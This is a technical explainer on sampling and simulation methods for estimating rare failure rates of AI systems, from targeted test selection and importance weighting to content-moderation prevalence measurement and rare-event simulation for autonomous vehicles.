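| Accuracy of the model | Failures in the set | Random | Cross-entropy | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 95 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 44.6 | 11.9 |
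| 98.7% | 132 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| 93.6% | 641 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 24.9 |
| 80.7% | 1,934 | 37.9 | 33.8 | 106.1 | 70.8 |
| 70.5% | 2,952 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 131.2 | 108.7 |

DeepEST with confidence found 23 times as many failures as random sampling for the most accurate model and 2.3 times as many for the least accurate. Targeting helps most when failures are rare, provided the score is good. But a failure rate of 1% is far higher than the rates that matter for a driverless car or a large chat service, so the factor of 23 may not carry over to them.

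The version that finds the most failures doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of accuracy, even after sampling weights correct for oversampling likely failures. For the most accurate model, sampling with the combined score found far fewer failures than sampling with confidence alone, but the mean squared error of its estimate was about an eighth of random sampling's. With confidence alone, the error was slightly higher than random sampling's. Guerriero and colleagues later compared eight methods and found the same trade-off. DeepEST exposed the most failures in seven of nine combinations of image set and risk score, but its accuracy estimates from 200 labels were among the worst.

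### Probabilistic sampling for language models

Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, applied seven of these methods to DistilBERT, a small language model used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model got 11% of 50,000 reviews wrong. Among 200 reviews selected for labelling, DeepEST, using the model's confidence scores, found 76.4 failures on average, compared with 21.9 for random sampling. However, random sampling was one of the two best methods for estimating accuracy on the same 50,000 reviews.

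Some of the other counts are easy to misread. One method appeared to find 350 failures in a set of 1,821 sentences, although at the stated accuracy the set holds only about 141. The count includes repeats because the method can draw the same sentence more than once. Confidence and entropy rank the sentences identically, because with only two classes entropy falls whenever confidence rises. Yet one method found 70.1 failures with entropy and 18.7 with confidence, which is fewer than random sampling found. The difference must come from how the experiment turned the scores into selection probabilities.

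Sorting reviews into two classes is very different from what a chat model does. One conversation can run to many pages, and the people checking it may disagree about what counts as a failure. Most researchers outside the large companies also lack real usage data. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates an operational distribution by using the sizes of benchmark datasets as a stand-in for how often people ask each kind of question. This is a reasonable way to compare statistical methods, but it can't show which signals would help find rare failures among real users.

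### The confident error that nobody reports

The signals above can all miss the same failure. Suppose a chat model gives the wrong deadline for an ordinary tax form. The answer is fluent, and the model gives it a high probability. Other models learned from the same outdated web page and agree, as does the new version running silently. The question resembles thousands of earlier ones, no rule covers tax forms, and the user believes the answer.

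DeepEST had a mild version of this problem. On the most accurate model, the confidence-based version stopped finding many new failures as the budget grew to 400 and 800 labels, because the model was confident about the failures that remained. The distance-based version then overtook it. Combining signals therefore helps, but only with errors that at least one of the signals can detect.

Part of the review budget should therefore go to cases drawn at random from all traffic. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 conversations a week from a service that handles a million, and draw 400 of them at random. A failure that sets off no signal and occurs once in 10,000 conversations happens a hundred times a week. The random draws have only about a 4% chance of including one in a given week, but about an 88% chance over a year. If a year of random draws contains no unsignalled failures of any kind, the rule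 of three puts their combined rate below about 1 in 7,000. This bound is weak and takes a year to get, but the other 1,600 weekly reviews, chosen using signals, give no bound on these failures.

People also need to check a random share of the cases that an automatic grader labels. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee about failures that testing has not yet revealed, and extends it to tests in which a cheap grader, such as a language model, labels the failures. The guarantee then requires every true failure to have some chance of being checked against a correct label. If people check only the cases that the grader flags, they will never check a failure that it always passes.

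The right size for the random share is unsettled. Guerriero and colleagues set it at 20% and advise tuning it for each new model and dataset. A team with well-tested signals and a backlog of known failures can use a smaller share, while a team that has just moved its service to a new country or group of users probably needs a larger one.

### What to log, and who may read it

A driverless car's log needs the raw sensor data as well as the list of objects the software detected, because the list may leave out the object that mattered. It also needs the software version and the car's commands, and it should cover some time before and after the event. If a remote assistant took part, the reviewer needs the question, the images as they appeared on the assistant's screen, the answer and the time of each. The reviewer needs the images to tell whether the assistant misread a clear view or didn't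 have one.

For a language model, the equivalent is the whole conversation, including the developer's hidden instructions, every tool call and its result, the model version and the settings that control randomness. The log also needs a copy of each document the model retrieved, since a web page may change before anyone reviews the case. A content moderator needs the post, its surrounding thread and the rules in force at the time. Every log should record which signal picked the case and how likely the case was to be picked, because the sampling weights depend on this.

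A car that records continuously may overwrite most of its sensor data and keep only the moments around a trigger. By the time an analyst asks for random cases, the recordings of uneventful driving are gone, so the car has to save some moments at random as it drives.

Privacy limits which records an organisation can keep and review. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Software can blur faces and remove names before a reviewer opens a case, but redaction sometimes removes the evidence. If a model reveals a stranger's home address, a filter that deletes addresses will hide the failure. Short retention periods limit exposure, but the records will be gone if a complaint arrives after the deletion date. Asking for consent respects users' wishes, but those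 who agree may use the service differently from those who refuse, so a random sample of their conversations may not represent all users.

Suppose reviewers are not allowed to read 10% of conversations, and the failure rate in the rest is 1 in 10,000. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.9 in 10,000, if none of the unread conversations contain failures, to about 10%, if all of them do. The upper extreme is implausible, but reading more of the permitted conversations can't rule it out. Software that applies the triggers to the unread conversations and reports only totals can narrow the range without showing anyone the text, at least for failures that a rule can recognise.

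## How can a sample chosen for trouble still give a true failure rate?

Suppose a team uses a risk score to pick 2,000 cases, and reviewers find eight failures. The failure rate in this sample, 1 in 250, is far higher than the rate across the whole service, but the team can work out the overall rate if it recorded each case's chance of selection.

### Counting each failure by its weight

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed the standard correction. Let yⱼ be 1 if case j is a failure and 0 if not, so that the total number of failures is T = Σ yⱼ. If the selection procedure picks case j with probability πⱼ, the estimate of T is

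T̂ = Σ yⱼ / πⱼ,

where the sum runs over the cases in the sample. The factor 1/πⱼ is the sampling weight, or design weight in textbooks such as *Unequal probability sampling*. A failure with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when it turns up, which makes up for the nine times in ten when it doesn't.

To prove this, let δⱼ be 1 if case j enters the sample and 0 otherwise. Then T̂ is the sum of δⱼyⱼ/πⱼ over all cases, where only δⱼ is random. The average of δⱼ is πⱼ, so the πⱼ cancel and the average of T̂ is Σ yⱼ = T. Dividing T by the number of cases gives the prevalence.

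The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the risk score. A bad score makes the estimate less precise but still right on average. The proof does require every πⱼ to be known and above zero, and in practice either condition can fail.

Nobody knows the probability that a user will complain about a given failure, so complaints have no usable weights. The same is true of cases that an engineer picked because they looked interesting. Survey statisticians call such hand-picking purposive selection, and Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared it with random sampling within groups. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sampling from finite populations*, the paper became influential because it set out the advantages of probability sampling over purposive selection. A team can still use complaints by having reviewers read every case that has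 one. Each of those cases then has a selection probability of 1 and counts once, and a random sample can cover the rest.

Cases that have no chance of being sampled are a worse problem, because weighting can't correct for their absence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, leaves private messages out of its prevalence figures, so those figures don't measure violations there. Teams can also create such gaps by accident. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes practice at YouTube, Liu (2019) warns about setting selection probabilities from past failure rates. If a group of low-scoring videos has produced no violations so far, its estimated rate is zero and the formula stops sampling it. Later samples then contain no videos from that group, so they can't correct the estimate if it is wrong.

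Unfinished reviews also change the probabilities. Suppose a team sends 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk cases to reviewers, who start with the riskiest and finish only half of the low-risk ones. Each finished low-risk case should then count twice as much as planned. Liu recommends post-stratification, which divides by the number of cases reviewers finished in each score group. This works if, within a group, failures are as likely to be finished as other cases. If failures take longer to check, the finished cases will contain too few of them, so Liu advises waiting until few reviews are missing.

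### A million events and 2,000 reviews

Suppose a service logs 1,000,000 events in a week and 100 of them are failures. A risk score flags 10,000 events, which contain 80 of the failures, and the other 990,000 contain the remaining 20. Reviewers have time to check 2,000 events.

If they draw all 2,000 uniformly, they can expect to find 0.2 failures on average. Each event has a 1 in 500 chance of selection, so each failure in the sample counts as 500. About 82% of samples contain no failures and give an estimate of zero, while a sample with one failure gives an estimate of 500. The estimates average 100, with a standard error of 500 × √0.2, or about 224.

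Now suppose the reviewers draw 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged events. A flagged event has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and a weight of 10, and an unflagged event has a 1 in 990 chance and a weight of 990. The reviewers can expect 8 flagged failures and about 0.02 unflagged ones. The weighted estimate averages

10 × 8 + 990 × 0.0202 = 80 + 20 = 100,

which is the true total.

The number of rare failures in a random sample has a variance about equal to its mean. So the flagged half adds 10² × 8 = 800 to the variance of the estimate, or about 710 after correcting for the review of a tenth of all flagged events. The unflagged half adds 990² × 0.0202, or about 19,800. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 143.

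The reviewers find 40 times as many failures, but the standard error falls by only about a third. More than 96% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged events. A failure appears among them in only about one sample in fifty, but when it does, it adds 990 to the estimate.

Moving reviews between the two groups changes both results.

| Flagged events reviewed | Unflagged events reviewed | Failures expected | Standard error of the estimated total |
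|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.2 | 223 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 334 | 1,666 | 2.7 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 | 143 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 12.8 | 223 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 14.4 | 315 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 16.0 | no valid estimate |

The estimate is most precise when only a sixth of the reviews go to flagged events. This split follows from Neyman allocation, a rule that makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here that product is 10,000 × 0.089 = 890 for flagged events and 990,000 × 0.0045 = 4,450 for unflagged ones. The unflagged events vary little in outcome, but there are so many that they should get most of the reviews. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) also derives this rule for data with a rare class.

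The rows towards the bottom of the table suit a team that wants to find failures to fix, while those near the third row are better for estimating the failure rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models.

The failures that the score misses limit the precision of the estimate, however the team splits its reviews. Even if the team could review all 10,000 flagged events without using any of its review budget, and spent the whole budget on unflagged ones, the standard error would still be about 100. A score that misses a fifth of the failures can therefore cut the variance to about a fifth at best, however many failures it helps to find. If the score caught 99 of the 100 failures instead of 80, the even split would have a standard error of about 43.

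A useful estimate therefore still takes many reviews. To get the standard error down to 20, the reviewers would need about 200,000 uniform draws. With the score, they could reach the same standard error by reading all 10,000 flagged events and about 47,000 unflagged ones. That is less than a third of the work, but still 28 times the original number of reviews.

### How much to favour risky cases

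Real risk scores usually have many levels. Liu derives a rule for choosing how strongly to favour high ones. Let p be a case's share of the target population, g its chance of being a failure given its score, and q its probability on each draw. The part of the variance that depends on q is Σ g·p²/q, and the choice that makes this smallest is

q ∝ p√g.

An event's chance of selection should rise with the square root of its risk of being a failure. In the worked example, a flagged event is about 400 times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one, so it should be about 20 times as likely to be selected. The third row of the table uses this ratio.

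Selecting cases in direct proportion to their risk gives the same variance as uniform sampling, as substituting q ∝ p·g into the formula shows. In the fifth row, for example, flagged events are 400 times as likely to be selected as the others. That sample contains 64 times as many failures as a uniform one, but its estimate is no more precise.

But the best split depends on the failure rates within the groups, which the team is still trying to find out. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) call Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring a deployed model, because estimating the variances would itself take many labels. Their method gives each group reviews in proportion to its size and favours risky cases within each group. The grouping limits the damage if the score is poor.

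Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, tested this on six datasets with known labels by drawing 250 to 1,000 samples with each method. They measured relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of uniform sampling divided by that of the method. In one private dataset, the model got 0.44% of 342,035 cases wrong. With 500 labels, the relative efficiency there was 2.57 for grouping alone, 4.18 for risk-based selection alone and 6.32 for the two together. With 2,500 labels, risk-based selection alone did slightly better than the combination, 4.86 to 4.53.

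An efficiency of 6.32 means a standard error about 2.5 times smaller, a larger gain than any in the worked example. Real gains of this size are possible when the score misses few errors. But the researchers tried several strengths of targeting on data with known labels, and a team without labels can't do that. Targeting can also do slightly worse than uniform sampling. On a breast-cancer dataset with 50 labels, selection by risk score alone had a relative efficiency of 0.92, while the combination reached 1.65.

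YouTube's results were closer to the worked example. Liu reports that targeting more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30%.

### When the low-risk part yields nothing

About 98% of the samples in the even split contain no unflagged failures. In those samples, the analyst sees around eight flagged failures, estimates a total of around 80 and calculates a standard error of about 27. The true standard error is five times as large. The calculated figure is too small because the sample shows no variation among the unflagged events, which account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

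Liu found the same problem in simulations. When a sample of 1,000 included no violations from the lowest-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. Targeting makes such a sample more likely because it draws fewer cases from that group. In a simulation designed to resemble YouTube's data, the usual interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) was unreliable until the sample reached about 100,000. YouTube instead uses a stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a small number of imaginary cases to each group so that finding no violations in a group doesn't imply that its rate is zero.

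By the rule of three, if a sample of 1,000 unflagged events contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 3 in 1,000. The 990,000 unflagged events could therefore include up to about 2,970 failures. If 2,000 events drawn uniformly from all events contained no failures, the upper bound on the total would be about 1,500. Uniform sampling can therefore be better for a team that mainly wants an upper bound.

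A low-risk sample that contains no failures also makes the risk score look better than it is. A filter's recall is the share of all failures it catches, which is 80% in the example. A reviewer who found eight failures among the flagged cases and none in the unflagged sample would estimate recall at 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this misleading impression of perfect recall in searches for relevant documents.

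Recall matters to regulators as well. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that plain accuracy is uninformative because most posts break no rule, so a filter that removed nothing would score very well. The paper recommends reporting recall along with precision, the share of removals that were correct. A platform can calculate recall by dividing the number of violations it acted on by the estimated total number of violations. In the paper's simulations, estimating recall took a much smaller sample when posts were sampled within groups formed by a trained classifier than when they were sampled purely at random.

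For some very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, which is a sensible way to report a sample with too few positives. In Meta's example, a limit of 0.04% means that no more than 4 views in 10,000 showed the violation, but the true figure could be anywhere below that. Meta adds that small changes in the limit between reports may not reflect any real change.

Teams can also prevent extreme weights when they draw the sample. Liu describes defensive sampling, which draws a fraction λ of the cases from the operational distribution and the rest by risk. No case can then have more than 1/λ times the weight it would have in a plain random sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, which puts the limit between 2 and 10 times. The even split above is close to a λ of 0.5, since an unflagged failure counts 990 times instead of 500, which is nearly double.

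### Pinterest's daily measurement

By 2026, the image-sharing platform Pinterest had been using targeted samples for more than a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail.

Pinterest counts views, which it calls impressions, because one violating post might reach nobody or a million people. Let Cⱼ be the number of impressions that post j received that day, and let Yⱼ be 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if not. The prevalence is

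θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ,

the share of the day's impressions that went to violating posts.

Each post also has a risk score sⱼ from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. Where a score is missing, as it may be for a new post, the system fills in a typical value such as the day's median. It then gives every post the weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν · (sⱼ^γ + ε).

A larger w makes a post more likely to be drawn, unlike a sampling weight, which corrects for unequal selection. The exponents ν and γ control how much impressions and the risk score, respectively, affect w. With both at 0, every post is equally likely to be drawn. In production both are 1, so if two posts have equal impressions and risk scores of 0.5 and 0.02, the first is 25 times as likely to be drawn. A post's probability on each draw is pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ.

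The small constant ε gives even posts with a score of zero a chance of being sampled. Without it, the estimate would leave out any violations among those posts. Adding ε removes this bias but does little for precision. In the paper's simulations, ε is one in a million, so a post with a score of zero would count about a million times as much in the estimate as a post with a score of 1. Liu's defensive sampling would prevent such large weights.

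To draw the sample, the software gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/wⱼ and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. High-weight posts tend to get smaller results, so they enter the sample more often. The software can process posts one at a time and hold only m of them in memory, which helps when there are tens of millions of posts a day. This method never picks a post twice, whereas Pinterest's main formulas assume that repeats are possible. Dobi and colleagues report that sampling with and without repeats gives similar estimates when the population is large. Liu warns that the difference can cause bias when a few very popular items have a high chance of selection.

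A language model then labels the sampled posts according to a written policy, and experts check the labels because labelling errors need a separate correction. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), AI tools will also contribute to Meta's prevalence measurements, starting with its next reports.

Finally, Pinterest estimates the prevalence with a ratio:

θ̂ = Σ (CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ (Cⱼ/pⱼ),

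where both sums run over the sample. The top estimates violating impressions and the bottom estimates all impressions. A ratio of two estimates has a slight bias, but it becomes negligible in large samples. With Pinterest's settings the formula becomes simpler, because pⱼ is proportional to Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε). The impressions cancel, and each sampled post counts 1/(sⱼ + ε) times.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 posts contains 200 with a score of 0.5, of which 50 break the policy, and 800 with a score of 0.02, of which 2 do. The raw share of violations is 5.2%. Ignoring the tiny ε, each high-scoring post counts 2 times and each low-scoring post 50 times, so the estimate is

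(50 × 2 + 2 × 50) / (200 × 2 + 800 × 50) = 200 / 40,400,

or about 0.5%. The two low-scoring violations count as much as the fifty high-scoring ones, and finding one more of them would raise the estimate by a quarter.

The same sample also gives prevalence by country, age of content or part of the site. For each sampled post, Pinterest stores the number of impressions from each segment and uses that number in place of Cⱼ. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes how Pinterest also uses the labelled sample as a reference for a cheaper measure in product experiments.

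### Effective sample size and the limits of targeting

Pinterest's dashboards report an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information if the weights had nothing to do with failure. With aⱼ as the weight of a sampled case, here Cⱼ/pⱼ, the formula is

ESS = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

It equals the number of draws when all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 when a single case dominates.

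A lower effective sample size doesn't always mean a less precise estimate. The even split of 2,000 reviews in the worked example has an effective sample size of only about 1,020, but its standard error is a third lower than that of uniform sampling. The formula accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights but not for the precision gained by finding more failures. A low value is best used as a warning that a few cases have too much influence. Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in the sample and the width of the interval.

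Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly to target by simulating 300,000 posts, of which about 0.5% broke the policy. They drew 10,000 posts at a time, 500 times for each setting of γ, the exponent on the risk score. Raising γ from 0, which ignores the risk score, to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46% and raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%. At γ = 2 the interval narrowed by about a further 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws. At γ = 4 violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few very large weights dominated every estimate, so the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and wider than at γ = 0.

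Liu's square-root rule explains most of this. In the simulation, the chance that a low-scoring post breaks the policy grows with about the 4.5th power of its score. The rule therefore gives an exponent of about 2.25, close to the best one that Dobi and colleagues tried. An exponent of 4 makes sampling nearly proportional to the risk itself, and the rule predicts little or no gain in precision from that.

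The right exponent therefore depends on what the score means. If the score were an accurate probability of violation, the rule would give γ = 0.5, and Pinterest's production setting of 1 would be no more precise than ignoring the score. Dobi and colleagues advise teams to compare γ = 0 with γ = 1 for a few days on each new policy. They then recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above a set minimum.

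They also simulated a risk score that gets worse over time, as may happen when people learn to evade the models behind it. Even with a severely degraded score, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size hardly changed, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem, but the number of violations in the sample fell by more than half. Whenever Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within their uncertainty.

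Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check its estimates against known values. In production, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by impressions alone. These factors don't show how much more precise the estimates became. The evidence that intervals narrow comes from simulated posts.

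The published figures give some indication of how rare the violations are. In the policy area with a factor of 10.8, Pinterest labels about 10,000 posts a day and can typically detect a relative change of 5%. If that means a change between two weekly averages, as in the company's alerts, each daily estimate needs a standard error of about 3.4% of its value. This requires at least about 870 violations a day, or 8.7% of the posts labeled. Dividing by 10.8 suggests at least about 0.8% of views in that area were of violating posts, which is about 80 times the failure rate in the worked example.

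## How does simulation reach failures that have not yet happened?

In a simulator, engineers can create a situation that is missing from the logs because no car has encountered it yet, such as a lorry shedding its load in fog. They can then run it thousands of times without endangering anyone.

Failures are still rare in a simulator. Let P₀ be a model of the operational distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of traffic, weather and sensor errors. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, a tester draws situations from P₀, runs the system in each and counts the failures. If the failure rate is one in a million, the tester needs about 100 million runs to estimate it to within 10%. Importance sampling and splitting reduce that number by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without estimating how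 often they occur.

Many of these methods use a safety score f(x), which is lower the closer a run came to failure. In driving, a common score is the shortest time to collision during the run, where time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A run counts as a failure if its score is at or below a threshold γ, so the probability of failure is p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ).

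### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

In importance sampling, the tester draws situations from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are more common, and estimates the failure rate as

p̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · P₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if not. The ratio P₀/q does the same job as a sampling weight.

Suppose a drone crashes whenever the wind from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, and the sideways wind follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The drone will crash about once in a million flights. If the tester instead draws winds from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 standard deviations, half the runs end in a crash, and about 540 runs are enough to estimate the real crash rate to within 10%.

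The tester in this example already knew which winds were dangerous. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in operation. Every failure would have the weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p.

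The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal proposal in rounds. (This differs from the cross-entropy sampling of logged data described earlier.) The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as the average speed of the car behind, and starts with the settings that match P₀. In each round, the tester runs a few thousand situations, keeps the worst 1%, and moves the settings towards values that make those situations more likely. The kept situations count according to their weights, so those that are common in real traffic have more influence. Each round therefore produces more dangerous situations than the one before. After the last round, the tester draws a fresh sample from the most dangerous proposal found and calculates the weighted estimate.

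O'Kelly and colleagues tried this on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The car under test drove among five others, whose behaviour the team had modelled on video of real highway traffic. The search could adjust about 500 quantities, including starting positions, speeds and the habits of the simulated drivers. In the resulting proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster. For a driving system that used lidar, this proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation and cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. For a camera-based system, it produced up to 18 times as many.

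Those gains don't count the runs used to find the proposal. For the lidar system, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the estimate took another 100,000. The most severe events had an estimated probability of about 12 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller standard error, about 4.5 in a million. For the camera-based system, the search took only 20,000 runs, and the calculated standard error for the most severe events was less than half what plain simulation would have given with the same total number of runs.

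The cross-entropy method also needs a score for how close each run came to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied cases where the tester sees only success or failure. One was a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell in about one run in 110,000. Falls were too rare to learn what caused them, so the team trained a failure predictor on records from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk.

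This method found a fall by the simulated humanoid in a median of 33 runs, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car, it needed 198 times fewer runs. Estimating the failure rate was harder, because an estimate has to cover every weakness, while a search can succeed by finding one. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the humanoid needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction, and the car needed 750 instead of 11,000.

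Uesato and colleagues chose situations for the estimate by applying the square-root rule, which Liu derived for YouTube, to the predicted risk. The predictor is useful only if earlier versions of the system fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates a new one, the predictor may assign the new weakness a low risk.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

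Suppose the drone also crashes in an equally strong wind from the right, so its true failure rate is two in a million. A tester who knows only about wind from the left uses the same proposal as before. After about 540 runs, the tester gets an estimate of one in a million with a calculated error of 10%. The estimate is half the true rate, and the tester cannot detect the mistake from the sample.

The weighted formula is still right on average, because the proposal can produce a strong wind from the right. It does so about once in 10²¹ runs, and that crash would count about 10¹⁵ times as much as an ordinary one under P₀. In practice, the tester will never see that crash, so every estimate will be too low. The calculated error is small because it reflects only the one kind of crash in the sample. If a proposal produces some failures rarely, rather than almost never, most estimates are too low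 and a few are far too high. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in driving tests. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares failures found by the cross-entropy method with those found by plain simulation. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced noticeably too few failures in two regions and too many in a third, which contained a relatively rare kind of failure.

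The highway estimates may have the same problem. O'Kelly and colleagues ran 1.3 million plain simulations of the lidar system as a check. At one threshold, these gave a rate of 133 in 100,000, while the cross-entropy estimate was 108, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Across both driving systems, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one at seven of the eight thresholds. A proposal that undersampled some failures would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because estimates at different thresholds reuse the same runs.

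Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain simulation alongside importance sampling and using the estimate from plain simulation if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it only helps if failures are common enough for plain simulation to find. Liu's defensive sampling, which mixes in some draws from the operational distribution, has a similar limit, because a few hundred ordinary flights are very unlikely to include a one-in-a-million wind. A better safeguard is to search for failures in several ways before choosing a proposal. A tester who has found both dangerous winds can draw half the sample around each, and about 540 runs will then give the correct rate to within 10%.

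### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting, a version of which engineers call subset simulation, avoids having to choose a proposal in advance. It uses the fact that a car has to come fairly close to a collision before it can come very close. If F₁ to F₆ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, and F₆ is the failure itself, then

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F₆ | F₅).

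If each factor is 0.1, p is one in a million, and the tester only ever has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

The tester starts with 1,000 runs drawn from P₀ and sets the first threshold so that the worst 100 fall below it. Those 100 runs are the starting points for the second level. The tester makes a small random change to the situation in one of them and runs the new situation. If the score is still below the threshold, the new situation normally joins the sample; otherwise, the tester counts the old one again. Another rule rejects some changes that make the situation less likely, so that the sample keeps the proportions of the operational distribution. The tester repeats this until the second level has 1,000 runs, then uses the worst 100 to set the next threshold. By the sixth level, about 100 of the 1,000 runs are failures.

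With 1,000 independent runs, an estimate of a probability of 0.1 has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. When estimates are multiplied together, their relative variances roughly add, so six levels give a relative variance of about 0.054 and a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. Splitting takes about 6,000 runs to reach this precision, while plain simulation would need 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or about 18.5 million.

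The real saving is smaller, because runs that differ by small changes resemble one another. If this triples the variance at each level, the error rises to 40%. Plain simulation would need about 6.2 million runs to match that error, still a thousand times as many.

Splitting can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose half of all failures begin in an unusual way that accounts for only 1 in 2,000 of the runs below the first threshold. There is a 95% chance that none of the 100 runs kept from the first level begin this way, and small changes to those runs will probably never produce one that does. The final estimate will then be about half the true rate.

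In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the hard thresholds with gradual ones. Situations stay in the sample but count for less the further they are from failure, and this penalty gets steeper at each level. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score to find changes that bring a run closer to failure. Between levels, a neural network reshapes the distributions to overlap more, which makes it easier to estimate the ratio between them.

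On each problem, the researchers gave every method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they reported over ten trials.

| Problem | True failure rate, per 100,000 | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusty wind | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
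| Racing car, first controller | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second controller | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill, splitting did worse than plain simulation because the failures lay in a thin, curved region that was hard to explore by small changes. The controller there was mathematically proven to succeed from any starting position in a given range if the car started at rest, but a tiny random starting speed was enough to cause failures. The two racing controllers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often. Plain simulation could not distinguish them at the most severe levels of failure.

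### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. Here the actions are disturbances, such as a sudden turn by another aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely disturbances generally earn less. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, and any other run receives a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure earns the highest total reward.

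This procedure doesn't give a failure rate. The program causes failures on purpose, so the share of its runs that fail depends mostly on how well it searches. The probability of the most likely path to failure isn't the failure rate either, because the system can fail in many other ways.

Lee and colleagues searched simulated encounters for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, plain simulation found none.

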